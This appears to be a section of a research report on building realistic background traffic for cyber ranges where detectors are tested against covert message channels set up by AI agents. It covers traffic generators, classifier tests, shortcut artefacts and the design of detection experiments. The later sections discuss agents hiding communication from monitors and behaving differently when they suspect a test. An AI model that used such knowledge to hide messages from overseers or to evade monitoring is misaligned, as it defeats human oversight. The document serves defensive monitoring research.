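A generative model learns from a recording and then produces records that were not in it. In the most common design, the model reads the records in order and predicts the next one. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the records that came next in the recording. To generate traffic, software draws a record from the model's predictions, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

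TempoNet, the generator that Moore and colleagues built, uses a neural network to condense the preceding records into a short list of numbers. It combines this summary with the time of day and the day of the week to draw the gap $\tau$ before the next record. It then chooses a source address, a destination that suits the source, and a size, duration, protocol and ports that suit the pair. The gap follows a mixture of $K$ log-normal distributions:

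$$p(\tau) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{\tau\sigma_k\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(\ln \tau - \mu_k)^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

Each component has a typical gap, set by $\mu_k$, and a spread, $\sigma_k$. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1. One component can produce the millisecond gaps between connections in a burst and another the gaps of minutes between bursts, while a single rate cannot produce both.

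Generators differ in how much of a packet or session they produce. *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic* (Tran, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares four of them.

| Generator | How it represents traffic | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| NetShare | Table of flow records | Flow statistics and some header fields |
| NetDiffusion | Image made from packet bits | Headers of up to 1,024 packets, without internet addresses |
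| TrafficLLM | Text made from packet headers | Header values for the first packet of each flow |
| NetSSM | Sequence of packet bytes | Packet headers for a whole session |

Some models generate values that must be converted into packets before a sensor can read them. According to *TrafficLLM* (2025), a separate program does this and gives each packet a default Ethernet header, the part that identifies the sending and receiving hardware. If a team mixed these packets with other traffic, a detector could learn to recognise the default header.

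Moore and colleagues compared TempoNet with three other generators using earth mover's distance, which measures how far one distribution has to shift to match another, so lower scores are better. For the gaps between records on a large company's network, TempoNet scored 0.58, a Bayesian model 3.93, a language model called GReaT 6.39 and NetShare 30.54. On campus traffic, however, GReaT matched the gaps more closely than TempoNet did, and the Bayesian model came closer to the hourly pattern.

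Their detection experiment is more useful here. They trained three anomaly detectors on recorded harmless traffic, on TempoNet's imitation of it and on GReaT's, then tested them all on the same week of recorded traffic. The table gives the detectors' F1 scores for attacks.

| Detector | Trained on recorded traffic | On TempoNet's traffic | On GReaT's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
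| LSTM autoencoder | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| One-class SVM | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The autoencoder and the SVM performed almost equally well after training on recorded traffic. After training on GReaT's traffic, the SVM seemed nearly twice as good as the autoencoder, so a team relying on that traffic would have wrongly concluded that the SVM was much better. With TempoNet's traffic, the scores were much closer to those from recorded traffic.

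These scores are weak evidence of performance at the low false-positive rates that a working network needs. The researchers set the autoencoder's threshold at the 92nd percentile of its errors on harmless traffic, so about 8% of harmless windows would raise an alert. The invented office, with 12,000 windows a day, would get about 960 false alarms daily. A generator can reproduce most ordinary traffic well enough for this test and still get the rarest 0.1% completely wrong.

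### Right totals, wrong sessions

Researchers usually judge synthetic traffic by comparing its overall distributions with those of real traffic. *NetSSM* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) shows that traffic can match closely on this test and still be poor training data for a classifier. The paper measures how closely generated addresses, ports and protocols match real ones, using a divergence that is zero for identical distributions. NetSSM scored 0.05, NetDiffusion 0.06 and NetShare 0.18. Classifiers trained entirely on each generator's traffic then identified applications in real traffic with accuracies of 97%, 16% and 13%, respectively.

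Distributions of single fields don't capture the order of packets. Shuffling the packets of a recorded session would leave every count of addresses, ports and sizes unchanged, but it could put the reply before the request. Chu and colleagues make the same point about traces whose connections begin in the wrong order. Some of NetDiffusion's traces were so irregular that analysis software could not open them until the researchers corrected them.

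Drawing each value from its own distribution also loses information about which values occur together. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (2026) tested a simple generator of traffic to AI services that draws packet sizes, times between packets and directions independently. It measured the match with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The generator scored 0.134 for packet size but 0.513 for the total bytes in a flow.

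An invented example shows how this can happen. In the real traffic, half of all flows consist of 100 packets of 100 bytes and half of 100 packets of 1,400 bytes, so each flow totals either 10,000 or 140,000 bytes. A generator that draws each packet's size independently matches the distribution of packet sizes exactly, but nearly all its flows total around 75,000 bytes, which never occurs in the real traffic. The KS statistic is 0 for packet size and 0.5 for total bytes. A detector that uses data volumes would learn the wrong totals as normal.

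Better generators reduce these errors. *State Aware Traffic Generation for Real-Time Network Digital Twins* (2025) describes a generator that tracks each connection's state. Its KS scores for web and other traffic were all below the 0.38 to 0.85 reported for four earlier models. NetSSM learns the order of packets within a session, including how several connections interleave, but not their timing, so its developers offer the option of copying the gaps between packets from a real recording. It is also slow. A 10,000-packet trace took about 20 minutes, so a million packets would take around 33 hours on the same hardware. Its output is still a file, so, like a recording, it cannot respond to a live agent.

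Habits that last for weeks are even harder to reproduce. *Studying the Role of Synthetic Data for Machine Learning-based Wireless Networks Traffic* (2026) compared how strongly traffic depends on earlier traffic in real and synthetic data. The average error was 0.21 from one time step to the next and 0.31 over six steps. NetSSM trained on samples of 100,000 bytes, or roughly a thousand packets, which is far too short to show that someone uploads a report every Friday. TempoNet reproduces a whole network's daily and weekly rhythms, but Moore and colleagues say it reproduces combinations of the two, and gradual change, poorly. It also tends to either produce too many rare events or omit them.

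Rare events matter most for false alarms. A team using a model that failed to reproduce the nightly script in the earlier example would underestimate the office's false alarms as badly as a team that had never heard of the script. Generating more traffic would not help. If the training data contain 12,000 harmless windows, generating a million more adds no observations of real behaviour, because the new windows are based on the model's assumptions about it.

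*Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (2026) also found that one of its main classifiers did worse on anomalous traffic than on normal traffic, although classifiers trained on its synthetic records reached about 93% of the performance of those trained on real records. Some researchers have a language model write records from a description of the network instead of using recordings. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) tried this for Wi-Fi and found that the models had difficulty with the random variation of radio signals. The model with the best overall similarity was not the best on individual fields such as packet length, so the ranking of generators depends on the measure.

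A learned generator does not remove the privacy problem either. Tran and colleagues tested whether an outsider could tell which traffic files a model had trained on. In the worst case, the outsider identified 88% of the training files with a false-positive rate of at most 1%. After minimal training, models reproduced up to 35% of the addresses and other identifiers in their training data, and up to 100% under other conditions. Addresses that occurred more than 1,000 times were the most likely to reappear, and these often belong to important servers. Chu and colleagues found that NetSSM never reproduced a whole trace, but a new trace can still contain real addresses. Anonymising the training data often made the output less realistic than adding noise did.

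### Choosing a method

None of these methods provides both live services and the full variety of a real office's traffic, but a team can combine them. It can run the agents on a range with simulated users and working services, capture the agents' traffic, and insert it into a recording of the network it wants to protect. The range then determines how the agents behave, while the number of false alarms depends on the recording. A team that only wants to count false alarms can run the detector directly on the recording, without inserting or replaying anything.

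| Method | Live agents that react | Offline test of a detector | False alarms at large volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users and imitation services | Best choice, because services answer | Usable, but limited to habits the team has modelled | Weak, because a few users repeat the same habits |
| Replay on the range | Only as traffic for sensors to watch | Useful for checking live sensors | Useful for load tests, but repetition adds no variety |
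| Agent traffic inserted into a recording | Unsuitable | Best choice, if the insertion leaves no artefacts | Insertion unnecessary |
| Long recording of the target network, read directly | Unsuitable | Supplies only the harmless traffic | Best choice, if recent and not sampled |
| Learned generator | Unsuitable | Possible substitute when nobody can share a recording | Adds volume, but may lose rare habits |

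## Checking the background traffic and measuring its effect on detection

A team has to check the background traffic it produces, whichever method it uses. Comparing counts and sizes is not enough, because traffic can match on both and still have its packets in the wrong order. A stricter check is to train a classifier to tell the generated traffic from real traffic.

### Telling generated traffic from real traffic

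If a classifier can distinguish the range's background traffic from real traffic, the two differ, and a detector may be relying on the same difference. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes this test in five steps.

1. Label equal numbers of real and generated examples, such as one user's traffic over one day.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside.
3. Train a classifier on the rest.
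4. Measure its accuracy on the examples set aside.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

Guessing averages 50% accuracy, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test examples. With 400 examples, guessing would exceed 54.1% less than 5% of the time, so a higher score is good evidence of a flaw in the generated traffic.

A lower score is much weaker evidence that the traffic is sound. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier whose true accuracy is 55% would exceed 54.1% in only about 64% of tests of this size. The omission of a rare habit is even harder to detect. Suppose the generated windows are perfect except that they omit a habit found in 1% of real windows. The best possible classifier would recognise the windows with that habit and guess at the rest, so its accuracy would be 50.5%. The team would need about 62,000 test windows for an 80% chance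 of noticing the omission. In the invented office, with 12,000 windows a day, a detector that flags the habit every time would raise 120 extra false alarms daily.

All of a user's days should go either into training or into testing, or the classifier may learn to recognise individuals. The team should also run the test on two samples of real traffic, for example from two departments. If the classifier separates those with 70% accuracy, then 70% accuracy in separating real from generated traffic is no cause for alarm. If the classifier can distinguish generated traffic from real traffic only through a feature that the detector doesn't use, such as the issuer of a certificate, the flaw won't affect that detector.

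### PHASE and the simulated users it caught

The most detailed test of this kind on simulated users is PHASE, a classifier that Lamp and colleagues trained on connections recorded over three terms on a university network. Five people, including network administrators and faculty members, used address and name records to separate people's computers from all other devices. They labeled only desktops and laptops with fixed addresses as human, which excluded phones.

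| Term | Days | People's computers | Other devices | Accuracy | Precision for human activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 51 | 50 | 229 | 97.0% | 79% |
| Autumn 2024 | 125 | 103 | 250 | 93.9% | 91% |
| Spring 2025 | 115 | 117 | 258 | 95.4% | 85% |

PHASE divided each device's day into 1,440 one-minute steps. For each step it used the number of connections, their ports, duration and final state, the order of events within them, and the packets and bytes in each direction. It did not use addresses. Accuracy was still 94% to 98% when human and non-human devices counted equally, so it wasn't high just because non-human devices were more common.

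The researchers then scored the default Caldera persona on its 14 virtual machines. A score of 0.5 or more meant that a day looked human. The autumn model gave the highest average of the three models, 0.31, and the summer model gave 0.24. To find out why the scores were low, the researchers used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a score. At 3:31 p.m., when real users were busy, the simulated users made few connections and exchanged little data, and both lowered their scores.

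Lamp and colleagues made only one change, which was to have each simulated user do nothing for an hour after a random number of tasks, as if at a meeting. Scores rose under all three models, even though the problem was too little traffic and an idle hour produces even less. The pauses may have given the day a more natural rhythm, but they did not make the simulated users exchange more data while working. A team that keeps adjusting a persona until its score rises is also fitting it to one classifier, so it should keep a different classifier, or another term's data, for the final check.

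PHASE is also a looser test than the one Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe. It was trained to separate people's computers from other devices, with no simulated users in the training data, so a persona could score as human without behaving like a real person. We also can't be sure that behaviour explains the low scores. The persona ran on virtual servers, and the non-human training examples included servers and virtual machines, so the scores may partly reflect the type of machine. One of the three most influential features was the number of bytes the sensor had failed to capture, which may depend more on the monitoring equipment than on the user. Scoring the same machines with the persona switched off, and then with a person at the keyboard, would help show whether behaviour explains the scores.

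### Removing what a covert channel would not change

The classifier test can reveal flaws in the background traffic. A team also has to check whether its detector relies on flaws in how the range generates the agents' traffic. The team can remove every feature that a real covert channel would not affect, such as a machine's hardware address, its operating system and the date of the experiment, then retrain the detector and see whether detection falls. Features that describe how much a machine transmits, when and to whom can stay, because sending a message changes them.

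Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, ran such a check on 3.6 million records from a test network of small connected devices. The attack most like a covert channel was DNS beaconing, in which an infected machine signals its controller through name look-ups. Three of the four models detected about 28% of the beacons when using all 75 features, but none of the four detected any when using only the 55 features that describe traffic behaviour.

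They conclude that the models had memorised the attacker's address, which is plausible because one machine sent 99.5% of the attack traffic in six of the seven categories. But they had also removed ports and application details, some of which a defender could legitimately use. Goldschmidt and Chudá suggest replacing each exact address with a general category such as local or external, a milder treatment that suits this case. A detector can then still use the fact that a machine contacted an outside service.

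The date was an even stronger shortcut, because Roy and Minu's test network had recorded different types of attack on different days. When they added timestamps to the behavioural features, one model's F1 score, averaged over attacks and harmless traffic, rose from 92.6% to 99.3%. A simple linear model did not improve, so a team has to check for this shortcut with the detector it plans to use.

A fall in detection suggests an artefact, but an unchanged score does not rule one out. In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) removed suspect features in three stages and tested the same model on its own network and on a different one.

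| Features removed | F1 on the same network | F1 on the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Time to live | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| Time to live and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| These, plus three describing TCP connections | 0.997 | 0.81 |

The same-network score barely changed, presumably because the remaining features contained much of the same information. Even the best version wrongly flagged 27% of harmless traffic on the other network, far too much for daily use. A more direct check on a range is to swap the machines, so that agents run on the users' template and simulated users run on the agents' template. If the detector starts flagging the users, it has learned to recognize the template.

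Removing artefacts doesn't always lower detection. *SweepSketch* (2026) describes a detector for floods of traffic spread over many addresses. In its first test, on attacks whose destinations and timing the researchers had rewritten, the detector scored an F1 of 0.90. With the attacks in their original form amid harmless traffic, it scored 0.99. Floods are much easier to detect than messages between agents, but the result is a reason to run the check before assuming that artefacts explain a detector's success.

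### An experiment with four backgrounds

These checks can find flaws, but they can't show how many percentage points the flaws add to a team's detection rate. To measure that, the team has to change the background and hold everything else fixed. Hürten and colleagues came close when they recorded one attack scenario against four backgrounds. The flood of failed look-ups ruined their classifier's results, but more realistic pauses between actions and a longer recording lowered its F1 score only slightly, to 0.82 and 0.83. The mix of traffic seems to have mattered more than the amount, but the flooded recording also had eight times as many flows as the original, so the comparison does not separate the two.

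A cleaner experiment would have four arms, with either 50 or 500 harmless machines, and with or without users on the platform that carries the agents' messages. The platform must be present in all four arms, or the agents would have to use a different channel. In the arms with users, their platform traffic should replace other traffic, so that each machine makes as many connections as in the arms without users. The number of machines then determines the volume of traffic, and platform use adds variety. The agents, their task, the sensor and all detector settings except the alert threshold stay the same.

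The team would proceed as follows.

1. Run each background for 30 days without agents. A detector that learns normal behaviour gets the same number of earlier days in every arm.
2. Set the threshold in each arm so that the detector raises 12 false alarms a day, the most that the invented office's analysts can handle.
3. Release the agents in 20 one-day runs per arm, with ten channels in each run.
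4. Count the channels detected and the time from each channel's first message to its first correct alert.

The order of the runs should be random, so that no arm coincides with a particular week. In their experiments on Crate, Nyberg and colleagues drew the conditions at random before each run. They also waited half an hour after restoring the network to let it settle.

The team should keep every score as well as the alerts, because the detection rate can stay the same while the margin between true and false matches shrinks. *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* (2026) tests a detector that compares traffic the researchers generated with traffic records to find the hidden service that received it. When the researchers added real background traces, the best false match rose from 0.39 to 0.68, while the weakest true match was 0.72.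 A threshold of 0.7 still separates them perfectly, but the margin shrank from 0.33 to 0.04.

### How many quiet windows are enough

Thirty quiet days with 500 machines provide 360,000 windows for estimating a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Some networks need a much lower rate. A team needs about 300,000 independent windows without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its detector flags fewer than one harmless window in 100,000. This figure comes from the same calculation used earlier for 500 windows.

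Medical researchers use the same calculation when no patient in a small trial has a side effect, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 474,000 windows. To have a good chance of passing, the detector needs a true false alarm rate considerably lower than the target. If its true rate is one in 200,000, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 windows without a false alarm. At one in a million, the chance is 74%.

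Simulated machines repeat themselves, however, so their windows are not independent. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* applies to patients who share a doctor. If each machine contributes $k$ windows and the correlation between windows from one machine is $\rho$, the effective number of windows is

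$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

If windows from the same machine have a correlation of only 0.01, 300,000 windows from 50 machines (6,000 each) are equivalent to about 4,900 independent ones. A test with no false positives would then support a claimed false-positive rate of about 61 in 100,000. The same number of windows from 500 real machines (600 each) would be equivalent to about 43,000 independent ones and support a rate of seven in 100,000. The correction is rough for events this rare, but it shows why adding machines helps more than adding days.

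Even the machines may not be independent if they all run the same simulator, because a habit that its developers left out is missing from all 50. In an extreme example from Atif and Ali's own work, one setting made 15,000 altered attacks identical, leaving what they call "an effective sample size of one". *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* describes two rats, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a p-value of 0.00000027, while the correct analysis, with two animals, gives 0.287.

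Small samples still appear in current work. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a detector for connected devices on 137 harmless windows, one for each minute of a recording, and reported a false-positive rate of 2.92%, or four windows. Each window covered four minutes and shared three with the next, so the windows were not independent, and only 34 separate ones fit into the recording. Even with 137 independent windows, the true rate could be as high as about 6.6%.

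### An invented set of results

The figures below are invented to show how a team would read the experiment. The intervals are based on an assumed correlation of 0.1 between channels in the same run, which makes them about 38% wider than they would be for 200 independent channels. The last column uses a false-positive rate of 0.1% in every arm, which means 12 false alarms a day with 500 machines and 1.2 with 50.

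| Background | Detected at 12 false alarms a day (95% interval) | Median time to detection | Detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 machines, no platform users | 88% (82–94%) | 3 hours | 65% |
| 500 machines, no platform users | 66% (57–75%) | 11 hours | 66% |
| 50 machines, with platform users | 71% (62–80%) | 9 hours | 30% |
| 500 machines, with platform users | 29% (20–38%) | Over 24 hours | 29% |

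The thinnest background overstates detection by 59 percentage points compared with the fullest (interval 48 to 70). A team with only the thinnest background could remove 23 of those points, lowering its result from 88% to 65%, by choosing the threshold for the size of the real office. The other 36 points come from the missing platform users, and the team could not have discovered this part of the error by changing the threshold on that range.

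If real results looked like this, the team should spend its money on more varied traffic rather than more machines, because 50 machines with platform users produced almost the same result as 500 at the same false-positive rate. That would probably not hold for a detector that counts traffic on a shared link, where traffic from ten times as many machines would obscure the channel. Even the fullest background is simulated, so detection could be overstated by more than these results show. The team could get a better estimate by running the detector on traffic recorded in the office and setting the threshold on that recording.

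The calculation of time to detection must include undetected channels. If the team averaged the times for only the 29% of channels it detected in the last arm, the result might be eight hours, which would look faster than the median with 500 machines and no platform users. A median can also hide slow cases. The median delay in *SweepSketch* was at most 0.124 seconds, but the longest was 1,169 seconds.

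### What a range report should disclose

Readers can judge a detection rate from a range only if they know what the detector had to distinguish the channel from. A report should therefore give:

- the number of harmless machines, distinct user profiles, days and windows, and the length of a window;
- how the team produced the background, with software versions, settings and the dates of any recordings;
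- which services the agents could use for messages, and how much harmless traffic each one carried;
- the data used to set the threshold, and the number of false alarms at that threshold;
- the number of channels present and detected at the same threshold, with an interval that allows for repeated runs and machines;
- the time to detection, including channels that the detector never found;
- the results of the classifier test and the artefact check, with the features that mattered;
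- what the agents knew about monitoring, and whether they had any reason to avoid it.

Roy and Minu add that training and test data must come from separate recordings. When they split individual connections at random, the measured detection rate rose by up to 14 percentage points. They also ask for results by type of attack, because an average dominated by floods can hide a detector's failure to find any beacons. Hicks and colleagues ask for several independent training runs with different random seeds. The team should also publish its logs where possible. Nyberg and colleagues could not share their network or attacker, but they released the recorded events and the activity logs of the attacker and the simulated users, so others can recalculate the false alerts.

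*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* covered most of this advice in 2020, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still recommends reading the earlier paper's list of pitfalls before designing an experiment.

### Cost, repeatability and agents that notice the change

Four arms with 30 quiet days and 20 agent days each take 200 days in sequence, or 50 days on four copies of the range. Few teams can do that for every detector. They could instead capture the agents' traffic once, insert it into recordings of the four backgrounds and run each new detector on the files. A team that can run only two arms should use 50 machines with and without platform users, and apply the real office's false-positive rate to both. This would not measure the effect of volume, but the team can correct much of that error with arithmetic.

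Varied background traffic also makes runs harder to repeat. Hürten and colleagues deal with this by writing each simulated user's habits into a configuration file, with random delays and choices within set limits. Another team can then reproduce the same kind of day without reproducing every packet. Exact repetition helps to find faults in the equipment, but identical days add no new evidence about false alarms.

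Agents may behave differently on a busier network. They might send more messages through a platform that others are using, or spend longer on files that simulated users have left there. The experiment would then change the channel as well as the background. The team can separate the two effects by running one version that inserts the same captured messages into every background and another that uses live agents. The first shows how the background affects the detector, and the second shows the combined effect. A large gap between the two results would be worth reporting.

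Agents may also notice that a range with little background traffic is a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of such awareness roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real use. In realistic simulations of deployment, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The study did not involve network traffic, but it suggests that fuller background traffic could bring agents' behaviour closer to what it would be in real use.

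Background traffic probably can't fully prevent agents from suspecting a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some tasks look like tests whatever surrounds them, because nobody currently gives models such tasks in real use. An instruction to coordinate with copies of oneself across a company's network is probably one of them. Teams that can read their agents' reasoning should therefore record the runs in which an agent says it suspects a test, and report detection for those runs separately.
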